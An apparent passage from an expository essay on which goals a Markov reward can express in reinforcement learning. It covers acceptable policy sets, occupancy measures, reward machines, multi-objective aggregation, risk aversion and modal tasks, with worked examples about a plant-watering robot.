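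This solution makes the prescribed policy optimal, but sometimes no reward can make it the only optimal policy. Suppose the soil starts moist and the policy is to water every day. The soil then never dries, so it makes no difference what the robot would do with dry soil. A policy that waters moist soil but ignores dry soil would produce the same behaviour and earn the same return, whatever the reward.

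The ±1 reward also ranks suboptimal policies badly. If the goal is to water only dry soil, the robot loses as much by watering moist soil, which wastes a little water, as by neglecting dry soil, which may kill the plant. A designer who cares about this difference must specify more than the best policy.

### Alice and Bob

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies goals stated as behaviour in a given environment. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, maximizes his expected return. Alice can communicate the task only by choosing a Markov reward. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice cannot change it or the discount.

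One example from Abel and colleagues is a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start, though Alice presumably thinks the fire is worse. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three kinds of task, in which all policies are deterministic.

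- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have the same expected return, and every other policy must have a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different returns, provided that they all beat the rest.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies against each other and doesn't mind how the reward ranks the others.
- **A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length.** For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

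For each kind, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### Why some tasks have no reward

The proofs are easier if we rewrite the expected return. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, where an action taken after n steps counts as γⁿ rather than 1. These numbers are the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected return J is then

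J = Σ R(s, a)·ρ(s, a),

where the sum covers every state and action. A Markov reward therefore amounts to a fixed price for each action in each state, and two policies with the same occupancy measure always have the same return.

The two policies for soil that never dries differ only in a state the robot never reaches, so they have the same occupancy measure and no reward could separate them. Abel and colleagues give a similar two-state example, in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state the agent never enters.

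To illustrate their other counterexample, suppose the owner has two identical plants, which the robot visits in turn. On each visit it can feed the plant (action 1) or not (action 2). She wants to find out whether the plant food works, so the robot should always feed one plant and never feed the other, but she doesn't mind which one it feeds. The state is the plant in front of the robot, and the robot's actions don't affect which plant comes next.

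Let J(12) be the expected return of feeding the first plant but not the second, and so on. The number of visits to each plant is the same under every policy. If w₁ and w₂ are the discounted numbers of visits to the two plants, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for actions at each, then

J(12) = w₁R₁(1) + w₂R₂(2) and J(21) = w₁R₁(2) + w₂R₂(1).

Together, these contain each of the four possible terms once. So do J(11) and J(22), which means that

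J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22).

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward works, even if the acceptable policies are allowed to have different returns. The same argument applies to histories of two visits, since their returns add up in the same way.

Abel and colleagues add that no reward can express a task like this, whatever the discount, even if actions affect the next state. Suppose the agent starts in the first state and both acceptable policies are optimal. If one of them never reaches the second state, it ties with the unacceptable policy that takes the same action in both states. If both reach it, both actions are optimal in both states, so every combination of actions is optimal, including the unacceptable ones.

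This suggests a general rule for the strict version of acceptable sets. If every policy reaches every state, a reward can express a set exactly when the set consists of all policies that choose from a list of permitted actions in each state. The designer can then give +1 for permitted actions and −1 for others. Markov rewards can therefore specify which actions are permitted in each state, but can't require the agent to choose the same action in different states. For example, Abel and colleagues point out that in a grid where the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction".

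The looser version allows some additional tasks. Suppose the owner only requires that at least one plant be fed. If the three acceptable policies must tie, the equation above implies that the fourth ties with them. If their returns may differ, a reward of 1 for each feeding ranks all three above feeding neither plant. However, it also ranks feeding both plants above feeding one, even if the owner has no such preference.

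### A test for whether a reward exists

Expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so Alice can use linear programming to find out whether her task has a reward. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The test has four steps.

1. Compute the occupancy measure of each relevant policy.
2. Treat the rewards as unknown numbers between, say, −1 and 1. For each requirement that policy A beat policy B, write the inequality J(A) ≥ J(B) + ε. For each required tie, write an equation.
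3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
4. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

For the two plants, the requirements include J(12) ≥ J(11) + ε and J(21) ≥ J(22) + ε. If we add them and use the equation above, we get 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε can't be positive.

With ten states and four actions there are over a million deterministic policies, but Abel and colleagues prove that Alice only needs to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most thirty of these neighbours. The proof uses the fact that we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, we could reach it this way from an acceptable one. The first unacceptable policy on the path would then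 score at least as high as an acceptable one, which the checks rule out. So the optimal policies are acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must therefore pass through one of the policies that Alice checked. These all score below the acceptable ones, so the policy at the start of the path does too.

The test runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. But that size includes the task, and an ordering of all policies could have a million entries. The test also requires that Alice can use any number as a reward. If she can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

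Alice can look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their requirements. Abel and colleagues show that such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their example, the agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 switches states, so the agent should stay in state 1 and leave state 2. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the agent should leave state 1 and stay in state 2. No reward that depends only on the state suits both environments. The ±1 reward for actions does work in both, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards on actions.

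### How common the failures are

Abel and colleagues ran the test on small environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. Each set contained two policies, except when they varied the set size. They also varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

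In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no reward that could express them. The share of tasks with such a reward fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger and the policies in them became less alike. In many cases, a reward existed only if the acceptable policies were allowed to have different returns. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

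By the rule about combinations, if two policies that differ in several states are both optimal, so are the policies that mix their actions. Four states and three actions give 81 policies and 3,240 pairs of policies, but only 324 of those pairs differ in a single state. So if every policy reaches every state, nine pairs in ten have no reward that makes only those two policies optimal. Counterexamples are therefore not rare among arbitrary sets of policies, but nobody chooses goals by drawing policies at random, so we can infer little from this about how often a real designer would run into one.

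In another experiment, an agent on Russell and Norvig's grid slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Abel and colleagues used their method to design a reward for two very cautious policies, which make safe sideways moves near the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward expresses a different goal, so this result doesn't make it worse. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a reward designed this way, though this reward already encoded much of the target behaviour.

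### Are the counterexamples goals?

Bowling and colleagues reply to both counterexamples. They assume that a preference between policies comes from a preference between the lotteries over histories that those policies produce. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce the same lottery, so under this assumption a designer can't prefer one to the other.

This reply is convincing if the designer is certain about the environment. If she cares what the robot would do with dry soil, it is probably because she thinks the soil might dry out, for example in a heatwave. She can then include heatwaves in the environment, however unlikely they are. The robot will sometimes face dry soil, and the ±1 reward will make the prescribed policy strictly the best.

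The goal for the two plants violates temporal γ-indifference, the condition that a first step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations but can't reverse it. If the robot has fed the first plant, the owner would rather it didn't feed the second, but if it hasn't, she would rather it did. Bowling and colleagues' published argument considers only one of these two first steps, but the contradiction depends on both.

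Here the reply identifies the condition the owner violates but gives her no reason to change her mind. It is sensible to want to compare a plant that gets food with one that doesn't. Her preferences can also satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because she could assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot feeds exactly one of the plants throughout, and 0 to every other history.

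### Giving the agent a memory

The reward fails for the two plants because the state leaves out what the robot did to the other plant. Suppose the state at each plant also records whether the robot fed the other one on its last visit. After the first visit, we can give +1 whenever the robot does the opposite of what it did on the previous visit, and 0 otherwise. The robot then earns every reward only if it always feeds one plant and never feeds the other.

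This is state augmentation. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) likewise resolved the counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the linear-programming test to identify when a state contains too little information for the task, which can help a designer decide when to try state augmentation.

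The main drawback is that each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten facts can turn one state into 1,024. The agent also has to observe or remember those facts. If only the designer keeps track of them, the same action in what looks to the agent like the same situation can earn different rewards. Hyde and Santos (2024) point out in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that many learning algorithms guarantee an optimal result only for Markov rewards.

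A reward machine lets the agent store only the information needed to compute the reward. It has a finite number of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each step, and a rule for the reward. Suppose the plant owner objects only when the soil is dry three days in a row. Her machine can count the dry days in the current run, up to two. A moist day resets the count to 0. A dry day raises the count by 1 if it is below 2 and earns −1 if it is already 2. With two soil states and three counts, the robot needs at most six combined states, however long it runs.

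*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that sees a picture of itself in a grid. The picture shows whether the agent is standing on an item but not which items it has already visited, so the reward machine has to record them. In a treasure hunt from *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), an agent that sees a map and then visits two jewellers receives rewards of 10, 60 and 0 in turn, presumably because it has nothing left to sell to the second jeweller. In both cases, the reward is Markov when the environment's state is combined with the machine's state.

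Someone still has to design the machine or find a way to learn it. Hyde and Santos use integer linear programming (linear programming with whole-number unknowns) to learn machines directly from observed rewards, without requiring the designer to list the important events.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't express goals that require unlimited memory. For example, if the owner objects whenever there have been more dry days than moist ones, the robot needs a count that can grow without limit. Even unlimited memory doesn't help with goals that violate the independence axiom, because a reward that depends on the entire past still ranks policies by expected utility.

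### Other ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards, and determines for all 289 ordered pairs whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. Here, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may choose actions at random but can't depend on the past, and each discounted objective uses one fixed discount.

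Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Utility functions on whole histories can express everything that reward machines can, and arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure can express more. The most expressive option is a direct ranking of all policies, which can express any ordering of policies because it specifies the ordering itself.

Occupancy measures can express more than utilities on whole histories, even though they record only how often things happen. This is because if two policies without memory have the same occupancy measure, they also produce the same lottery over histories. This isn't true of policies with memory. For example, the robot could toss a coin once to choose one plant to feed from then on, or toss one at every visit. Both policies feed each plant half the time on average, but only the first gives the owner her comparison.

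Five of the more practical formalisms each express some ranking that none of the other four can.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A goal it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted return, with a finite memory | Avoid three dry days in a row |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a logical formula about the history is true | Reach the goal eventually, however long it takes |
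| Limit average reward | The average reward per step in the long run | Do well in the end, whatever happens early on |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted return, minus a penalty that depends on the probabilities of the actions | Keep choices unpredictable |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of the expected discounted return | Make an event at least 50% likely, with no credit for more |

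Each fails to express some goals. Linear temporal logic scores every history as 1 or 0, so in an environment without chance it can't put three deterministic policies in a strict order. The limit average ignores what happens in any finite initial period. Regularised learning can't express the goal for the two plants because its penalties add up state by state, just as rewards do.

Reward machines can't express "reach the goal eventually". Suppose the agent leaves its starting cell for the goal with probability q at each step. It is certain to arrive eventually if q is above 0, however small, but never arrives if q is 0. The goal therefore ranks all positive values of q equally and puts 0 below them. Subramani and colleagues prove that scores from reward machines change gradually as a policy changes, so they can't drop suddenly at 0.

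Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are generally impractical to optimize. Some of the equivalences they prove also need unrealistic resources. For instance, matching arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure with multiple reward functions may require one for every combination of state, action and next state, or 100,000 reward functions for an environment with 100 states and 10 actions.

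### Goals about how often things happen

Some goals depend on the occupancy measure as a whole rather than on a fixed reward for each action. The standard example is exploration, where the designer wants the agent to spread its visits evenly. She can measure this by the entropy of the visits, which is higher when they are more evenly spread.

Suppose an agent's first step commits it permanently to the left or right corridor. The entropy of its choice is 0 bits if it always goes left, about 0.47 bits if it splits 90–10, and 1 bit if it splits evenly. As in Szepesvári's constrained problem, no Markov reward can make a mixture better than both always going left and always going right, so none can express the goal of high entropy.

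The even split explores as much as possible by this measure, but no single run visits both corridors. If the designer wants each run to cover both, in an environment where that is possible, her goal is a preference over histories, and a reward with some memory can express it. We therefore need to know whether she wants the even split or coverage within each run before treating exploration as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis.

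The goal in the table of making an event at least 50% likely has the same structure. Someone with this goal is indifferent between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If we replace each option with certain failure one time in five, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.72, and the same person now strictly prefers the second, which violates independence. Subramani and colleagues ask whether such goals are reasonable despite violating the axioms, or unreasonable. The answer probably varies. A regulator might require a success rate of 50%, but few people with a stake in the event would be indifferent between probabilities above that.

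*Reward Is Enough For Convex MDPs* deals with objectives of this kind for which the average of two policies' occupancy measures scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Entropy is one example. This property makes optimization easier, but it also excludes some goals. If such an objective gives its highest score to both of the acceptable policies for the two plants, it must give the same score to feeding each plant at random half the time, which ruins the owner's comparison. A more general utility can avoid this, for example by scoring the size of the difference between how often the robot feeds one plant and how often it feeds the other.

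Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, consider what happens if the designer gets the utility wrong. They start from a range of utilities around her best guess and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across that range. Constrained problems are a special case if some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. The worst case is then taken over the weights on the constraints.

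Liu and colleagues prove that their main algorithms approach a policy that no small adjustment can improve to first order, though it may not be the best policy overall. They tested the algorithms on exploration and on the safety training of a language model, and the results were consistent with the proofs. The method protects the principal only if her true utility lies within the range the designer chose.

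## Several objectives, aversion to risk, and keeping options open

Designers often want to combine several rewards, and some want an agent that avoids risk or keeps its options open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a theorem about each of these three goals and concluded that a single Markov reward can almost never express them. By their definition, a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies, good and bad, in the same order as the goal does. The policies they consider may choose actions at random but can't depend on the past.

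The obvious reply to each theorem is state augmentation, which here means adding memory of the past to the state. With enough memory, a Markov reward can represent any goal that amounts to the expected value of a utility function on histories, but no amount of memory lets it reproduce the ranking of any other goal. A phrase such as "balance the two objectives" can describe either kind of goal.

### Maximizing the worse of two scores

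Suppose the plant robot has one reward, R₁, for the plant's health and another, R₂, for saving water. Each policy then has two expected returns, J₁ and J₂, and the owner needs a rule that ranks policies using both. Skalse and Abate prove in their first theorem that if any single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as such a rule, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ does too. The same holds for any finite number of rewards.

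The proof uses occupancy measures. Suppose a reward R reproduces the owner's ranking. Two policies with the same J₁ and J₂ tie under her rule, so they must also have the same expected return under R. The return under R therefore can't change unless J₁ or J₂ changes. All three returns are linear functions of the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays fixed whenever two others do is a weighted sum of those two, apart from a constant. (The printed proof cites a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open, which is false, because policies that never randomize lie on its boundary. Starting from a policy that gives every action some chance repairs the proof.)

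Now suppose the owner wants to maximize the worse of the two scores, and consider four policies.

| Policy | Health | Water | Worse score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | w₁ |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | w₂ |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4(w₁ + w₂) |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C should come first and the other three should tie. For A and B to tie with D, both weights must be 0, but then C ties with them too. Dropping the ties doesn't help, because no weights, even negative ones, put C first. If C beats both A and B, adding the two inequalities gives 0.8(w₁ + w₂) > w₁ + w₂, so w₁ + w₂ is negative and C scores below D.

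A reward that isn't a weighted sum can do better if it only has to rank these four policies. For example, if each policy is a single action, a reward of 0.4 for C and 0 for the others ranks them correctly. But the robot could also toss a coin to choose between A and B. This random policy has an expected score of 0.5 on each objective, so the owner's rule ranks it above C, while the reward ranks it level with D. Weighted sums are the only candidates left when the ranking must also cover random policies.

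The coin toss may not be what the owner wants, because one of the two scores is 0 in every run. If she wants each run to be balanced, her utility for a history is the lower of its two returns. C then has an expected utility of 0.4 and the coin toss has 0. This utility is a function of the history, so a reward can express it if the robot has memory. Without discounting, the robot can record both running totals and receive a reward equal to any change in the lower one.

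Memory doesn't help if she wants to maximize the worse of the two expected scores, because that goal violates independence. A and D tie, but mixing each equally with B gives (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0, 0.5) for D, so the first mixture is better. Skalse and Abate explain their theorem by noting that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This explanation fits the goal of balancing the scores within each run. But for expected scores, a randomized policy without memory is always enough, because it can match any occupancy measure.

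The theorem has exceptions when the rule is trivial. For example, if one score is never higher than the other, whatever the policy, the owner can use the reward with the lower score. Skalse and Abate state that this is the only exception for the worse-score rule, but they overlook the case of two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, where the owner can use either reward.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

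Suppose the owner puts health strictly first and uses water only to break ties. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward expresses such a priority if at least two of the rewards each distinguish between some policies and their rankings of policies are neither identical nor exactly opposite.

A large weight on health comes close but fails for some gambles. Suppose three policies score (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is health, with a weight of 1,000, and the second has a weight of 1. If the robot follows the third policy one time in 10,000 and otherwise the first, its average score is (0.0001, 0), for a weighted total of 0.1. The second policy's total is 1, so the weighted sum ranks it higher, although it is slightly worse for the plant. With a larger weight, the same problem occurs when the third policy is used even more rarely.

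Adding memory can't fix this, because a strict priority violates continuity. Hausner's multidimensional utilities are the natural replacement, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends his result to Markov decision processes. The paper identifies a condition under which preferences need a two-dimensional reward, and describes all such rewards for principals who satisfy memorylessness. It also shows that the best policies keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, which constrained problems lose. For example, with a fixed discount, the agent can find the actions in each state that are best for the first reward, then use the second to choose among them. It needs neither memory nor randomness, whereas Szepesvári's constrained agent had to randomize.

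Thresholds cause a different problem. Skalse and Abate consider a rule that counts how many scores reach their targets. Suppose the robot starts with a policy that misses a target and gradually mixes in a policy that reaches it. An expected return would change at a constant rate, but the count stays flat and then jumps. So no Markov reward expresses the rule unless all policies reach the same targets. A second rule maximizes J₂ among policies whose J₁ reaches a target and ranks the rest by J₁. Markov rewards fail to express it for similar reasons.

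Whether a scalar reward is enough also depends on whether the target applies to individual runs or to their average. If the owner wants as many runs as possible to reach the target, her utility is 1 for histories that reach it and 0 for the rest, and a scalar reward is enough if the robot remembers its total. If the target applies to the average, a good run can make up for a bad one, and a scalar reward is not enough even if the robot remembers the whole run.

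### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their first theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences we attribute to the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

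The members in Harsanyi's theorem correspond to the separate objectives, their utilities to the returns of the separate rewards, and the group's utility to the return of the combined reward. Both proofs rest on the same fact about linear functions. The result for rewards doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem, because there can be infinitely many histories and a given environment allows only some lotteries over them.

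Harsanyi's weights can be negative. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) prefers to allow this in case one of the preferences belongs to a sociopath and the group might want to give it negative weight. A stronger condition, that the group prefers an option whenever some member prefers it and no member prefers the alternative, makes all the weights positive.

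Harsanyi's theorem partly supports the reward hypothesis. A principal who accepts his conditions for her own objectives must accept a weighted sum of them, so a single number can represent everything she cares about. If she rejects every weighted sum, she must reject at least one of the conditions. The owner who maximizes the worse expected score rejects independence.

The owner who wants balance in each run gives up Pareto indifference instead. One lottery gives an even chance of histories scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another gives an even chance of histories scoring (1, 1) or (0, 0). Both have an expected health score of 0.5 and an expected water score of 0.5, so they are equally good on each objective taken separately. She still prefers the second lottery, because half of its histories are good in both respects. Her preference seems reasonable, and it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern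 axioms. It depends on which scores occur together, and the separate expected scores don't contain that information.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Weighted sums can cause problems if the objectives have different discounts. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play, and adds the returns from the two. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9.

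| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent adds the two returns afresh tomorrow, it gets the same table and puts off work again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the separate objectives and the combined preference all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which means the agent ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today and tomorrow. Suppose also that the combined preference satisfies Pareto indifference, depends on every objective, and can be formed from any objectives we choose. If there are three policies such that none is a mixture of the other two, then no combined preference that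 ignores the past meets all these conditions.

To see why, compare two continuations with different play values but equal work values. Only play can affect the combined preference between them. One day earlier, the difference between them is multiplied by play's discount of 0.5, so the combined discount must also be 0.5. But by the same argument, two continuations that differ only in work value require a combined discount of 0.9, so no single discount fits both cases. If the two discounts are equal, there is no conflict and a weighted sum works.

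The agent can avoid this problem by remembering how much each objective has already been discounted. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing now earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and gives up 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent sticks to its plan and works. The sum of the two returns is a utility function on histories, and it violates only temporal γ-indifference, because one day's delay shrinks different parts of the future by different factors. According to Pitis, the state needs just one extra number for each objective. In this example a count of the days would be enough, since the discounts don't depend on the agent's actions.

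Memory restores a scalar reward here, but the first day's preferences then override all later ones. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which gives up a little dynamic consistency so that later preferences have some influence. The agent keeps blending the weights it has carried forward with fresh ones. In his example, a person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If the agent uses only the old weights, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by the first day's standards. If it uses only fresh weights, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, for a value of 2.635. With 90% weight on the past, it plays once, works for fourteen days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.105.

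The objectives may also belong to different principals, such as Alice and her husband Bob, who share a household robot. They may well differ in patience, and then the robot needs the same kind of memory to serve them both consistently. The more patient person's influence grows over time. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, equal starting weights reach a ratio of about 357 to 1 after ten steps. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the couple's preferences determine the starting weights, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Pitis notes that it fails if Alice and Bob have different beliefs, and that the robot could apply its own probabilities to both their goals, though the result may be something neither of them would choose.

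### Aversion to risk

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5, to a certain return of 5, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually represent this preference with a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly. If utility is the square root of the return, for example, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. So a designer might look for a second reward whose return for each history is the square root of the original return.

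The second theorem of Skalse and Abate rules this out. Suppose the discount is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards give returns G₁ and G₂ that rank all infinite histories in the same order. Then G₁ = a + b·G₂ for some number a and positive number b, so replacing G₂ with G₁ doesn't alter any choice between gambles. The square root preserves the order of returns but doesn't have the form a + b·G₂, so no Markov reward can produce it.

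For example, suppose each step earns 1 or 0, the discount is 0.9, and the new return must be the square root of the original. Earning 1 forever has an original return of 10, so its new return must be √10, or about 3.16, which requires a new reward of about 0.316 per step. By the same reasoning, a step that earned 0 must still earn 0. But a history that earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards has an original return of 1, so its new return should also be 1, but it is only about 0.316.

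The general proof can follow the construction of utilities from break-even gambles, with discounted time in place of probability. Let b be the transition with the highest first reward and w the one with the lowest. With a discount of 0.5, the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. We can give b any share of the total weight by choosing the steps at which it occurs and filling the rest with w, just as binary digits can express any fraction. Any share is also possible with discounts above 0.5. So for any other transition x, some history of b and w has the same return under the first reward as repeating x forever. The two histories must also tie under the second reward, so x lies the same fraction of the way from w to b under both rewards.

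Skalse and Abate were unsure whether they needed the condition on the discount. They did, because the theorem fails for small discounts. Suppose the discount is 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 3 under another. The first step at which two histories differ then always decides which is better, because later rewards are discounted too heavily to change the result. So both rewards rank all histories in the same order, although the middle action's value is halfway between the lowest and highest under one reward and a third of the way under the other. This exception matters little in practice, since researchers typically use discounts of 0.9 or more.

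The theorem covers the standard risk-averse utility functions: exponential, quadratic and isoelastic. The isoelastic family includes the square root and the logarithm. Skalse and Abate print the exponential utility of an amount c as 1 − e^(αc), with α > 0. This falls as c rises, so anyone with this utility function would prefer less money to more. The usual form is 1 − e^(−αc), so a minus sign seems to be missing. The mistake doesn't affect their result, which allows α to be positive or negative.

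All of these are utility functions on histories, so state augmentation works again. Without discounting, the agent can store its total so far and receive the increase in the square root of that total as its reward. It needs to store the total because the right choice depends on it. An agent with nothing should take 5 for certain rather than the gamble on 11 or 0, but an agent that already has 100 should gamble, since √105 is about 10.25 and the average of √111 and √100 is about 10.27.

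Skalse and Abate note that the theorem doesn't apply in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never revisits a state before reaching the end of a branch, after which nothing more happens. Each state therefore records the past, and a Markov reward can transform returns in any way. They object that writing this reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments. Their objection is fair for a reward written state by state, but a running total is easy to compute in any environment. The problem is again the number of states, since the total can take a huge number of values.

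### Penalizing variance

Another way to express aversion to risk is to subtract a penalty for variance, which measures how far returns spread around their average. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to earn 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance results are equally likely and the penalty is 3 times the variance.

- If the agent always takes the 1, its return is 1 or 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.75.
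- If it always takes the opposite of what chance gave it, its return is always 1. The variance is 0, so the score is 1.

The best action therefore depends on the earlier chance result. If the state at the second step doesn't record that result, no Markov reward makes this policy the only optimal one, because under any Markov reward some policy that ignores the past is also optimal. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and propose augmenting the state to solve it.

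Augmentation makes the best policy expressible, because a designer can reward the agent for taking the 1 after bad luck but not after good luck. But it can't reproduce the whole ranking. Suppose the agent takes the 1 after bad luck, and after good luck takes it with probability q. The penalized score is 1 if q is 0, about 0.69 if q is ½, and 0.75 if q is 1. Any expected return would change at a constant rate with q, so it couldn't be lower at ½ than at both 0 and 1. The penalty violates independence as well as the fifth axiom.

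This is a weak counterexample to the reward hypothesis, though, because the goal is hard to defend. After good luck, the agent turns down a reward of 1 to keep its return from varying, even though accepting it would never lower its return. A principal who dislikes risk in the ordinary sense wouldn't want this, and a concave utility such as the square root never requires it.

### The ability to return

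The third theorem concerns goals about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, after the philosophical distinction between what is true and what must or could be true. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to stay able to return, whether or not it ever does.

Such a task can be represented by a reward that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For example, the agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and lose 1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start. If the environment is known, some ordinary Markov reward ranks policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition probabilities never affects the ranking.

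The first half of the theorem is easy, because once we know the environment, we can work out which states are traps and write the penalties into an ordinary reward. For the second half, imagine two houses that differ only in the balcony door, which opens from both sides in one house and locks behind the robot in the other. A robot that goes out and stays out produces the same history in both houses, so any reward that depends only on the history gives it the same return. But the owner objects only in the second house, where the robot can't come back.

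Remembering the past doesn't help, since the two pasts are identical. The state doesn't include the fact that the door locks. A designer could add "can return from here" to the state, but she would have to work this out for every state in every new environment. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments nobody has fully described.

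For many such goals, a better reply is to model the reason for the goal. The owner probably wants the robot to be able to return because she may one day need it indoors. She can include this possibility in the environment and reward the robot for coming when she calls. A robot on the balcony would then sometimes fail to come and lose reward in the second house, but not in the first. The same reward now works in both houses. However, she has to decide how much a missed call matters, so the absolute rule becomes a trade-off.

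This reply doesn't cover someone who values the option for its own sake. Her goal isn't a preference over histories, so it contradicts the first premise of the argument for one principal. The reply also doesn't cover a designer who wants protection against her own mistakes. Skalse and Abate point out that a simulation may underestimate how easily an agent gets from a risky state to an unsafe one. Telling the agent to avoid risky states would then be safer than telling it to avoid unsafe ones.

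They also sketch, but haven't implemented, a way to learn modal tasks. The agent learns to estimate how well it could perform another task, such as returning to the start, from each state, and its main reward depends on that estimate. To keep the agent away from risky states, the other task could be to reach an unsafe state, with a discount of 0.7. A state one action away from an unsafe state then has a value of 1, and a state ten actions away about 0.04. Subtracting this value from the ordinary reward penalizes the agent for being close to an unsafe state. The agent still receives one number at each step, but the number depends on what it has learned about the environment.

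### Keeping the objectives separate

*Scalar reward is not enough* proposes giving the agent a vector, with one number for each objective, instead of combining the numbers in advance. Part of its argument is that no weighted sum can rank some compromises first, such as policy C in the table above, which lies below the line between the two extremes. The paper also argues that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry.

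Its other arguments are practical. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its owner's priorities change and explain which trade-off led to a decision. It can also recognize an unfamiliar trade-off and refer the decision to a person. These are good reasons to build agents this way, but they don't affect whether a scalar could express the goal once someone has settled the trade-offs.

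The biological evidence in *Scalar reward is not enough* has the same limitation. If the state includes hunger and thirst, one Markov reward can value food more when an animal is hungry and water more when it is thirsty. The paper treats this change in relative value as evidence against any single objective.

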